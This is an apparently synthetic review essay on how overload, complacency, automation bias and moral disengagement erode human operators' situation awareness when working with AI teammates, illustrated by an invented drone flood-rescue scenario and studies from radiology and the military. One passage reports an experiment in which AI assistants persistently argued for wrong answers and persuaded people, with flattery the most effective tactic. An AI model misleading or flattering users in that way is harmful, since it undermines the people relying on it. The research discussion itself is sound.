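Overload can make people miss alerts. In the report about the unheard beeper, the reporter blamed the noise of the ward and the number of phone calls. In another of the German cases, a nurse covering too many operating rooms brought blood meant for a different patient, and a second check caught the mistake before the transfusion. The reporters attributed these errors to workload, but nobody tested whether they were right.

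Operators can guard against narrowing by scanning, or looking at every source of information in a regular round. Overload leaves little time for this. If thirty flags arrive in ten minutes, one every 20 seconds, and each takes 15 seconds to check, the operator has 5 seconds free before the next. A 40-second round of the gauges, batteries and mode indicators would then be spread over eight of these gaps and take 160 seconds.

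The water rises less than a centimetre in that time, so the operator can check the gauges later. But if the AI hands drone 2's camera to the operator just after they have looked at the drone's mode, the garage may go unwatched for more than two and a half minutes. This assumes the operator keeps up the round, which a tired operator may well stop doing.

### Complacency

Complacent operators could look at the information but rarely do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment, in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine's reliability was either constantly low, constantly high, or alternated between low and high every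 ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine alternated.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe a version with 24 people in more detail. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The routine detected 14 (87.5%) at the high setting and 9 (56%) at the low setting. When it missed one, a pointer on one of four meters shifted away from the centre, but a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

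After the fourth ten-minute block, people whose routine varied in reliability were detecting more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. The detection rate stayed low among people whose routine had constant reliability. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but its detection rate was still lower than the other group's.

Surprisingly, there was no significant difference between constant high reliability and constant low reliability. The low-reliability routine missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so a good record can't explain complacency about it. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form a fixed impression of a machine whose reliability never changed and would be less open to signs of failure. The result fits that prediction, though 24 people divided among four schedules may have been too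 few to reveal a difference between high and low reliability.

The instructions were also partly to blame. The researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks, but also warned them that the routine was not fully reliable and that they had to supervise it.

The 1993 study found that people were very good at detecting failures when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So complacency can also set in on busy shifts. An operator may monitor the AI well when that is the only task, but start leaving its flags unchecked when they also have to talk to the command centre. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also gives attention a central role, and concludes that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not prevent it.

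### Where people look when an AI helps them

In those experiments, the failures people missed were indirect evidence of what they were neglecting. Eye trackers can record neglect more directly, and much of the recent eye-tracking work with AI comes from radiology.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Jessie Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists using an AI detected breast cancer more accurately and looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* reports that 12 radiologists read images from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and that the AI scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

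Looking less at the rest of the breast saves time when the AI is right, but it could be dangerous when the AI misses a tumour there. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested incorrect AI suggestions on 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. AuntMinnie's article on the group's pilot study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, reports that when the AI wrongly raised no suspicion, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell by 32 percentage points, and their fixation rates fell too. With a fall of that size, a reader who had detected 80 of every 100 cancers would detect 48.

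These readers may have been complacent, or they may have looked and then accepted the AI's judgement over their own. The drop in fixation rates suggests that at least part of the failure was at Level 1.

AI assistance may sometimes widen the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspicious spots. The researchers prepared the boxes themselves but told the radiologists that they came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists found it 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with boxes first, so they may have searched more thoroughly because it was their first session.

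The three radiologists differed widely, which the average does not show. In 12 cases, the image contained a lesion but no box. Two of the radiologists did slightly better on these with the AI display than without it. The third, who was also the fastest and covered the least of the lungs, got 8 right without the display and only 2 with it. Twelve cases are too few for firm conclusions about any of them, but someone who depends heavily on the AI could go unnoticed in an average over many readers.

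People can look at the AI without looking less at everything else. In a small study of dental X-rays, *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, experts looked at the interface for about 5.5 seconds with AI and 2.3 seconds without it. The time they spent on the X-ray itself did not change significantly. They apparently took more time overall, which an operator with a queue of flags cannot do.

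People may also neglect the AI's own output. *GazeCopilot* (2025), a paper on AI help for programmers, summarises studies in which programmers gave less attention to AI suggestions. It also summarises a study in which students with little confidence in their own ability were more easily misled by AI output.

### Looking away from the person on the roof

In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Gommers said that radiologists who use AI should feel accountable for their own decisions. This assumes that feeling accountable makes people look more carefully, which the gaze studies above did not test.

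Moral disengagement may have a more specific effect. A disengaged operator would still want to do the job well, so they would keep scanning for what the task requires, such as new flags and the boat's position. But they would stop looking for anything that might make the choice morally harder. They might never open the close-up from drone 2, which would show whether the small shape on the garage is a child. This is an inference from Bandura's theory, not a measured result.

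Writers on military ethics use the term moral perception for knowledge of the morally relevant facts of a situation. Many worry that screens impair it. Royakkers and van Est, for example, warn that operators may see people as blips. Others argue that a screen can improve moral perception. Soldiers on the ground are often afraid, and fear can distort what they see. On one account of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, American soldiers feared that the villagers were guerrillas in disguise and interpreted everything according to that fear. A drone operator is not in physical danger and can watch a place through cameras for hours before anyone has to decide.

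Both sides argue from examples and general psychology, so neither has shown how much a screen changes what people notice. Both could be right, because much depends on what the screen shows. In the van, a heat camera can find a person in the dark but does not show their face, while an ordinary camera with a searchlight might show it.

An interface that hides the person affects every operator the same way, however conscientious they are. Moral disengagement matters when the operator could open the close-up with one click and doesn't. The two cases also differ morally. Since the Nuremberg trials, soldiers who followed a wrongful order can't defend themselves only by saying they were ordered to. Part of a defence is showing that they could not have known the relevant facts. An operator whose screen couldn't display the water level has that kind of excuse, but one who left the gauge closed doesn't,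 even though both know equally little about the water.

A military aviation research project may eventually provide measurements. Its researchers are developing a realistic mission simulator in which they track operators' eye movements and other behaviour during moral decisions with no simple right answer. They want to find a division of work between human and AI that supports the operator without causing overload, automation bias or loss of SA. The published summary describes aims and methods but no findings.

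To test the effect of disengagement, researchers would have to count glances at different kinds of information separately. For example, operators under normal conditions might look at the batteries 20 times in ten minutes and at close-ups of people 20 times. An overloaded operator might look at each only 8 times, while a disengaged one might still look at the batteries 20 times but open only 5 close-ups. A complacent operator should look less often at whatever the AI had seemed to handle dependably, whether or not it involved people.

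Real data would be harder to interpret. Close-ups take longer to study than a battery reading, so an overloaded operator might skip them first and look disengaged. An operator who dreads seeing a body might also open only 5 close-ups.

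## Level 2: understanding what it means

At Level 2, comprehension, the operator uses a mental model to judge what the perceived elements mean. An operator who has read every gauge and opened every close-up can still misjudge what is happening at the garage. For example, drone 2 might show a faint warm shape on the garage roof with a confidence figure of 62%. An operator who knows about floods considers the cold and the hours since the street flooded, and takes the shape for a person in wet clothes who has lost a lot of heat. The operator also assumes by default that the person is an adult who can hold on for a while. The operator then compares this assessment with the goal of reaching the people in greatest danger first.

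The operator also needs a mental model of the AI to know what 62% means. If the AI gives low figures to reflections from wet metal, the shape may be only a reflection. If it also gives low figures to people who have cooled down, the shape may be someone in serious trouble. Two operators with different mental models of the AI could answer every Level 1 question correctly and still reach opposite conclusions.

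### The ironies of AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley describes five ways AI makes working with it harder. The table shortens her wording, and the examples are invented.

| Irony | In the van |
|---|---|
| **1.** AI is still not that intelligent | The AI finds people well in ordinary floods but fails on a kind of roof it has never seen |
| **2.** The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | The operator still discounts flags over wet metal after an update has made them reliable |
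| **3.** The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its weaknesses | The operator feels well informed and so does not look at the gauges |
| **4.** The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Nobody knows that the AI underrates people under blankets |
| **5.** The more natural the AI's language, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it | "One adult on the garage, stable" reads the same whether the AI is 95% or 55% sure |

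The first irony is the most dated of the five. In 2023, Endsley could describe ChatGPT as an excellent mimic that only rephrased what was in its database. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, mentions a later system that won a gold medal at an international programming contest. But contest problems come with complete instructions, and Endsley mainly doubted that AI could handle novel situations and noisy sensors. The other four ironies don't depend on the first, because they predict more trouble as AI becomes more capable or more fluent.

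The second irony concerns mental models. A system that has learned from data has no list of rules to read, and even its developers may not know which features of a picture it uses, so operators must learn from experience how it behaves. Endsley cites research in which people formed highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and then resisted correction. Even an accurate model can go out of date, as with the flags over wet metal.

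Experience with people may also be a poor guide to an AI's errors. A human spotter who can find a child behind a chimney is unlikely to miss an adult in the open. An AI might find the child but miss the adult, because the adult is wrapped in a foil blanket and the AI's training images never showed anyone in one. A person who understands why bodies look warm in a thermal image can work out how the blanket would change it. Endsley notes that machine-learning systems lack the causal model they would need to generalise in this way.

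More recent experiments support part of the second irony. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

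People can learn how reliable an AI is within a few conversations, but only if they find out when it was wrong. The operator in the van gets little of this feedback, and only about flags that a boat checks. The boat's crew will discover that a flag was a ventilation outlet, but if the operator dismisses a flag, no boat goes there and nobody learns whether it was a person.

These assistants did not learn or change their methods. The closest thing to a change came in the last conversation, when some assistants that had been right four times argued for a wrong answer and still moved people towards it. However, only 24 people in the first experiment had such an assistant, and the last question was the one they had been least sure about.

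The evidence for the fifth irony is mixed. People usually judge information by cues such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other data, and a fluent sentence can omit all of these. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) assumes that fluent explanations make AI advice more credible. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. Jones and colleagues come closer, finding that their assistants were much more persuasive in conversation than when participants saw only a line stating the answer, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Since a conversation also contains arguments, this doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

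For the third irony, Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% thought autopilot improved their SA, while 45% said it had made them more complacent. Both may be true at different moments, because a driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more but may also stop paying attention. People are poor at noticing when their SA has dropped, so they don't know when to start checking again.

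The fourth irony is about hidden biases, which can spread to the operator. Endsley argues that people anchor on the AI's recommendation, meaning that they start from it and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. Researchers can measure how far advice moves someone with the weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

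If the operator first estimates a 40% chance that the shape is a person, the AI estimates 80% and the operator settles on 60%, the weight is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the operator ignored the AI and 1 if the operator adopted its estimate.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced the final one nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, but they also say it is generally rational to give half the weight to well-meant, independent advice, and the AI improved the experts' performance overall. About 7% of the time, experts gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI, which is a clearer harm than the anchoring.

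### When the AI's label replaces the operator's judgment

That 7% measures automation bias. An operator with automation bias, unlike a complacent one, may have looked at all the evidence and still relied on the AI's label to interpret it, which is a Level 2 failure.

A wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results don't show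 whether the radiologists overlooked the evidence or saw it and accepted the suggested interpretation.

Two experiments separate these possibilities better, because participants made their own judgment before they heard the machine's. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that they were deciding on drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

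A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. It had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the decisions were theirs. The participants identified the target again and chose whether to fire a missile. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 students | 423 people online |
| **Correct before the robot's advice** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
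| **Changed their identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Correct after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| **Made a missile decision that went against their first identification when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second, a humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

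The reversal rates include people who were wrong at first and were right to change their minds. Holbrook and colleagues report that people gave up correct answers less often than wrong ones. The averages from the first experiment allow a rough estimate of how often people gave up correct answers. Out of 100 disagreements, people would have started with about 72 correct answers, changed 58 answers and ended with 54 correct. This implies that they changed about 38 correct answers, or 53% of those they started with, and 20 wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70%, but it also implies that people gave up wrong answers less often than correct ones. That contradicts the reported result, so both estimates are tentative.

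When the robot agreed with people and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, even though its agreement was uninformative. This unfounded confidence fits the third irony.

It may have been reasonable for participants to follow the robot, which they had no particular reason to doubt. They were only about 55% confident at first, they could not look at the symbols again, and in the second experiment they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. An operator in the van, by contrast, can usually reopen the gauge. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task did not resemble real military identification and was not especially stressful, and they recommend that future studies include people with relevant training.

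In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake.

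These shares seem to include trials in which the AI was right or agreed with the participant, so they are not directly comparable with Holbrook's. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them judge when to rely on AI. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right during practice, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they could see that it was wrong. For the van, this suggests that an operator who knows roofs and floods well has some protection against wrong advice, even without knowing much about AI.

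### Falling back on a ready-made meaning

An overloaded operator can't combine the water level, the roof and the travel times, so they need a ready-made answer. They can take one from the AI's category or from a default in their own mental model, such as "people on roofs can wait". In the flooded town, both answers put the garage second. The operator may take this agreement as confirmation, although neither answer is based on the water level.

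Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images to test the effect of time pressure. Under time pressure, the experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. They also gave more weight to the AI. This was sensible on average, because the AI offset some of the harm time pressure did when they worked alone. Earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether people in a hurry rely on automation more or less. Perhaps some rely more on the automation and others on their own habits.

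Effort also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If approving the AI's ranking takes one click and changing it takes five, an operator with thirty flags waiting has a reason to judge the ranking acceptable.

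Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, expects a similar problem in air combat with armed drones that would fly beside a fighter jet under its pilot's supervision. If a drone's AI rapidly produced a list of targets, a rushed pilot might not notice that one of them was illegitimate, such as a civilian aircraft with an enemy tag. In the van, the AI might list twelve warm shapes as "vehicle engine" when only eleven are engines and the twelfth is a driver on the roof of a car. An operator who clears the whole list has seen the twelfth entry without interpreting it.

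Enemark adds that people in a fast and confusing situation may feel they have no choice but to trust the AI. He calls such trust forced and therefore false. He argues this without testing it, but it fits the results of a small study of health workers, most of them nurses. In that study, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. A questionnaire about trust may therefore miss operators who doubt the AI but follow it anyway.

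Handing mental work to a tool is called cognitive offloading, and it is often wise. Kahn gives the example of US Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the plane more safely. But people may also stop checking their own thinking, which puts comprehension at risk. In *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration*, Xiao, Men and Zhang (2026) call this metacognitive disengagement, which means that a person plans, monitors and reflects less during a task.

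In four experiments, 728 people wrote proposals for things such as smart home products. In the first, people whose AI supplied ideas scored 4.82 out of 7 on metacognitive disengagement, compared with 3.96 for those whose AI supplied only facts. In the third, people who could delegate the core of the work produced proposals that experts rated lower, at 3.95 out of 7 compared with 4.78. The experts did not know who had delegated.

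In the fourth experiment, a more complex task did not increase disengagement, but disengagement was associated with a larger loss of quality on that task. Overload might likewise make it more harmful to stop monitoring without making people more likely to stop. However, working on a complex proposal differs from handling thirty flags in ten minutes. Participants also rated their own disengagement, and those who agreed that "I rarely spent time planning" may just have been accurately describing work in which the AI did the planning.

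Metacognitive disengagement and moral disengagement can occur separately. A person can stop monitoring their own reasoning and still care deeply about the outcome, or monitor it carefully and use it to excuse themselves. The two may be connected, since Xiao and colleagues suggest that a change in how responsible people feel for the task could partly explain their results, but they did not measure that feeling.

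### "A low-priority detection"

Suppose the AI's list shows the person on the garage as "low-priority detection". The label is accurate, in that the AI did detect something and rank it low, but it leaves out both the person and the water. An overloaded operator who reads only the label doesn't know that someone may drown, which is an ordinary failure of comprehension. Moral disengagement could lead to two other losses, both inferred from Bandura's theory.

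An operator can understand the facts but not their moral weight. If the simulation were paused, they would correctly answer every question about the person and the water. Yet they give the garage low priority and leave it, as they might an unimportant email. If they heard the person shouting, they would learn nothing new about the water, but they might send the boat.

In the other, the operator cares about the person but misunderstands who is responsible. They believe that the AI has already taken the water into account, or that the command centre checks the rankings, when the check is their own job. This is a mistake about the division of work, so it is a Level 2 failure of teamwork SA. It may be an honest mistake caused by a bad briefing, but it becomes moral disengagement when the operator holds on to the belief because it is convenient. Telling the operator that the check is their job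 might reveal which it is, because someone who had made an honest mistake would then open the gauge, while a disengaged operator would probably find another reason not to.

Knowing who is responsible may not be enough to protect comprehension. The robot told Holbrook's participants that the decisions were theirs, but they still changed their answers most of the time when it disagreed.

### Does moral meaning belong in Level 2?

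On one view, comprehension includes moral meaning because it depends on the operator's goals. The goal in the van is to save lives, so an operator who sees the garage only as a list entry has missed what matters most about it. Some categories, such as "legitimate target", also combine fact and moral meaning. A pilot who knows a target's speed and height but hasn't grasped that it is illegitimate has failed to understand the situation.

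Holbrook's results give this view some support. Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. This difference appeared when they said which symbol they had seen, before they decided about the missile, so the moral stakes seem to have affected their interpretation as well as their choice.

The opposite answer is that SA is knowledge, and that caring about what one knows is separate from it. The identity of the symbol in Holbrook's task didn't depend on who might die, so a participant who let the stakes influence the answer was biased, though admirably. Researchers also can't mark a judgment of moral weight right or wrong. Two conscientious operators could agree on every fact in the flooded town and still disagree about whether two people in moderate danger should come before one in great danger. Scoring one of them as less aware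 would treat a disagreement about values as an error.

The claim that moral disengagement lowers SA also becomes circular if Level 2 includes moral weight. It would be true by definition, so no experiment could disprove it.

The second answer is more useful for research, as long as Level 2 still includes the morally relevant facts. These include whether the shape is a child, whether anyone else can reach the garage and whose job it is to check the ranking, all of which have right answers. By this standard, an operator has poor Level 2 SA if they misunderstand who is responsible, but not if they know all the facts and are unmoved by them.

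An operator who has come to treat the job as clearing a list may understand perfectly what each flag means for that goal. The analysts who write the questions therefore have to base them on the goals of the operator's role, not on whatever goal the operator is pursuing that night.

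## Level 3: anticipating what the AI and the situation will do

At Level 3, projection, someone who works with an AI teammate needs to predict how the situation will develop, what the AI will do next, and when the AI will need help.

In the van, the operator might expect the water to reach the garage roof in an hour and a half, drone 2 to leave for the school in five minutes, and smoke from a burning shed to reach the school in ten. The smoke will make the AI's flags unreliable, so somebody will have to watch the drone's camera. If the operator has thought only about the water, they may be on the phone to the command centre when the smoke arrives. Foreseeing all three events lets them call now and be free to watch the camera.

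People can easily fail to predict that a machine will need their help, because it may look normal while its performance is declining. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, gives an example from the Gulf War of 1991. The Patriot, an American air defence system, tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that soldiers would leave the computer running for so long. The soldiers did, presumably unaware that it needed restarting, and an Iraqi missile that the Patriot failed to intercept killed 28 people in a barracks at Dhahran.

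### Predicting an AI that plans

An operator who knows an AI's fixed search pattern can work out where each drone will be twenty minutes from now. Prediction is harder if the AI chooses each drone's next building from three candidates, depending on what it has just found. After five choices, drone 2 could have taken any of 3⁵ = 243 routes. If the operator has a 90% chance of predicting each choice correctly, and the chances are independent, they will predict ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

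The operator rarely needs to know the exact route. It may be enough to know that some drone will pass over the garage within half an hour. But such forecasts depend on knowing the AI's goal. If the AI is trying to search as many buildings as possible, it may never return to one it has already searched, even if the operator expects it to keep checking the garage.

Human teammates are easier to predict than AI ones, partly because they and the operator have had similar training. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about their work and their views on AI. One who usually works with more highly qualified paramedics tries to follow their thinking, to avoid "trailing behind while they're 10 steps ahead". Another said that people at nearly every level had been taught the same things. An operator can't predict an AI by asking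 what they would do in its place.

An operator who could predict an AI agent's behavior may get it wrong after an update. Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no “I” in HAT*, point out that developers keep changing AI agents, while people learn at a steadier pace and may not know what has changed or why. Suppose the drones used to fly home at 20% charge, but now return at 30% because the developers wanted a larger reserve in cold weather. If a drone uses one percentage point a minute, drone 2 will leave the garage ten minutes earlier than the operator expects. Some agents can also change how much they do by themselves during a task, so the operator has to predict those changes too.

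Older machines could also surprise their crews. *Machine Failing* describes one reconstruction of the USS Vincennes disaster, in which the ship's combat system gave the Iranian airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. The old number then went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about the old number, they got information about the wrong aircraft, which may be why several reported that the airliner was descending. Another explanation is that they misread its decreasing distance as decreasing altitude.

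People sometimes avoid automation they can't predict. The captain of the destroyer USS John S. McCain got used to running its navigation system in backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of the automatic functions. But backup mode removed safeguards and allowed crew at different stations to take over, which made it harder to predict who would be steering. In August 2017, about an hour after he switched to it, confusion over who controlled what led to a sharp turn and a collision with an oil tanker that killed ten sailors.

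### When there is no time to look ahead

Overload probably affects projection first, because projection burdens working memory most and is hard to do in pieces. If thirty flags arrive in ten minutes and the operator has 5 seconds free after each one, that adds up to two and a half minutes, enough to glance at every gauge. But if working out the boat's arrival times takes 30 uninterrupted seconds, the operator will never finish. They will keep starting again with the water level, and may eventually stop trying.

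An operator in this position looks less far ahead. They ask which flag to check next rather than where the boat should be in an hour. They may not think about the garage again until an alarm goes off for water at the edge of its roof, and by then the boat is half an hour away. In their review of earlier work, Hou and colleagues describe this as reactive rather than proactive coordination. Teams that respond to problems only after they occur have less attention left for looking ahead, so one late response makes the next more likely.

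The interviews give some support to this account. Clinicians look ahead on the way to a call, and one paramedic described looking up the protocols they expected to need. At the scene, some reported tunnel vision, in which they concentrate on the most urgent treatment and may miss other information. Nine of the 25 interviewees doubted that people rise to the occasion under stress, and several said they fall back on their training.

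A protocol is partly a forecast that someone else has made of what is likely to go wrong, with instructions for what to do about it. Clinicians who follow it benefit from projection without having to do any. This works well for typical cases, but clinicians often don't know which case they have, so a forecast made on the drive may be for the wrong emergency. Of the 25 interviewees, 19 described information becoming distorted between the caller and the ambulance crew. One had repeatedly arrived at calls about abdominal pain to find a patient in cardiac arrest.

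Hou and colleagues did not measure the levels of SA, so their interviews can't show that projection fails before perception or comprehension. They cite a simulator study by LeBlanc and colleagues that offers slightly stronger evidence. Under high stress, paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. This fits the idea that people under stress can still do what is automatic but struggle with what they have to work out on the spot, although the study, as described, did not test projection separately either.

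A shorter time horizon is sometimes right. A clinician whose patient has stopped breathing should not be thinking about the handover at the hospital. The short horizon becomes a problem when the operator keeps it after the emergency has passed, or when something slower, such as rising water, is more dangerous than the next item in the queue.

AI advice may lead people to look even less far ahead. Drawing on Endsley's work, Hou and colleagues warn that AI can replace an understanding of where a situation is heading with recommendations for one step at a time, and can hide how uncertain those steps are. For example, an operator might follow an AI's advice to "send the boat to the house" and later to "send the boat to the garage" without seeing that the second instruction comes almost too late.

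### Taking over at short notice

Operators who have to take over from a machine must predict almost at once what will happen next. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the Patriot missile system on and off since the late 1970s, expects this to be a problem for self-driving cars (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). He thinks experience with automated systems does not support the hope that drivers will quickly and smoothly stop what they are doing and take control in an unusual situation.

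The time a driver takes to grasp the wheel is a poor measure of readiness to take over, as an invented example shows. A car travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, sounds an alarm 8 seconds before it reaches a blocked lane. The driver has both hands on the wheel after 3 seconds, with 5 seconds and 150 metres left. They still have to notice the motorcycle in the next lane, judge its speed, predict whether it will be alongside when they steer out, and start to brake or turn. Someone who timed only the hands would record a successful takeover at 3 seconds, before the driver had predicted where the motorcycle would be.

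Endsley and Kiris found that people made decisions slowly after full automation failed, which supports part of this concern, but their participants were choosing routes rather than steering around an obstacle. Hawley's experience is mainly with air defence, so his forecast about drivers is an informed extrapolation.

### Leaving the person out of the forecast

Moral disengagement could damage projection more narrowly than overload does. An operator who disregards or distorts consequences, a mechanism Bandura described, could leave harm to other people out of an otherwise sound forecast. At half past seven, the operator might correctly predict that the boat will return from the house at half past eight, that drone 4 will need a new battery ten minutes later, and that the garage roof will be under water at nine, but not that a person will then be in the river.

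This is an inference from Bandura's theory rather than a measured result. It also differs from the worry about screens and remote work, where distance could hide a decision's effects even from someone who wanted to know them.

Future harm is probably easier to play down than present harm, because nobody can yet show that a comforting forecast is wrong. An operator who says that the person on the garage might climb to a higher roof, or that another boat might come by, is not necessarily disengaged, since either could happen. Selective optimism would be a better sign. An operator is applying different standards to equipment and people if they bring every drone home with spare charge in case of a headwind but allow no margin for the person on the garage.

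Researchers could look for this by freezing the simulation and asking an open question, such as "What will happen in the next two hours if the boat goes to the house first?" They would then ask directly what will happen to the person on the garage. An overloaded operator would probably get the times wrong too. A disengaged one might give accurate times, leave the person out of the first answer and then answer the direct question correctly. But a conscientious operator might give the same answers if they took the first question to be about the boat.

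### How errors carry upward

A forecast usually depends on what the operator has perceived and understood, so a weakness at Level 1 affects Level 3 as well. For a simple model, suppose the operator has a 0.9 chance of perceiving what matters, a 0.8 chance of understanding it if they have perceived it, and a 0.7 chance of projecting correctly if they have understood it. Then:

**chance of a correct projection = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50**

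The operator gets the forecast right only half the time, even though each of these numbers is fairly high. If overload cuts the chance of perceiving what matters to 0.7 and changes nothing else, the chance of a correct forecast falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39. The forecasts get worse even though the operator reasons as well as before about what they have noticed.

The numbers are invented, and SAGAT scores can't replace them. A projection score of 42% already reflects the forecasts that failed because the operator had missed or misunderstood something, so multiplying it by the scores for the lower levels would count those failures twice.

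The model also assumes that nobody can project correctly without first perceiving and understanding the situation. But the levels are not a fixed sequence, and experts can sometimes fill a gap with default knowledge. For example, an operator who has not read the garage's gauge may still know that this street always floods within two hours of the bridge flooding. To allow for this, we can add the cases in which a lower level fails but the operator's default knowledge still gives the right forecast.

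| How often defaults give the right forecast when a lower level fails | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| **Half the time** | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| **One time in ten** | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Overload lowers the chance of a correct forecast by about 11 percentage points when operators have no defaults, but by only about 3 when they have good ones. An experienced operator may therefore cope so well on ordinary nights that nobody notices how much they are failing to perceive. On a night when the river behaves unusually, the defaults will seldom be right, and most of the 11-point loss will return.

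### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The Patriot followed fixed rules and was not an AI teammate in the modern sense, but it classified targets by itself and could fire by itself. It needed an operator's permission to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less that it could misidentify.

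The investigators did not sort the errors by level of SA, so the entries in this table are an interpretation of their findings.

| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | The crew received no friendly reply from the aircraft and had little information from other units | The crews saw a missile track that, according to Hawley, was false |
| **Level 2** | They took a British aircraft for a missile | They took matching reports as confirmation |
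| **Level 3** | They expected the missile to hit them | The director did not expect an order to ready the launchers to make the system fire |

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first case. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery sent an electronic request for friendly identification, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. A second set of identification codes might have helped, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit.

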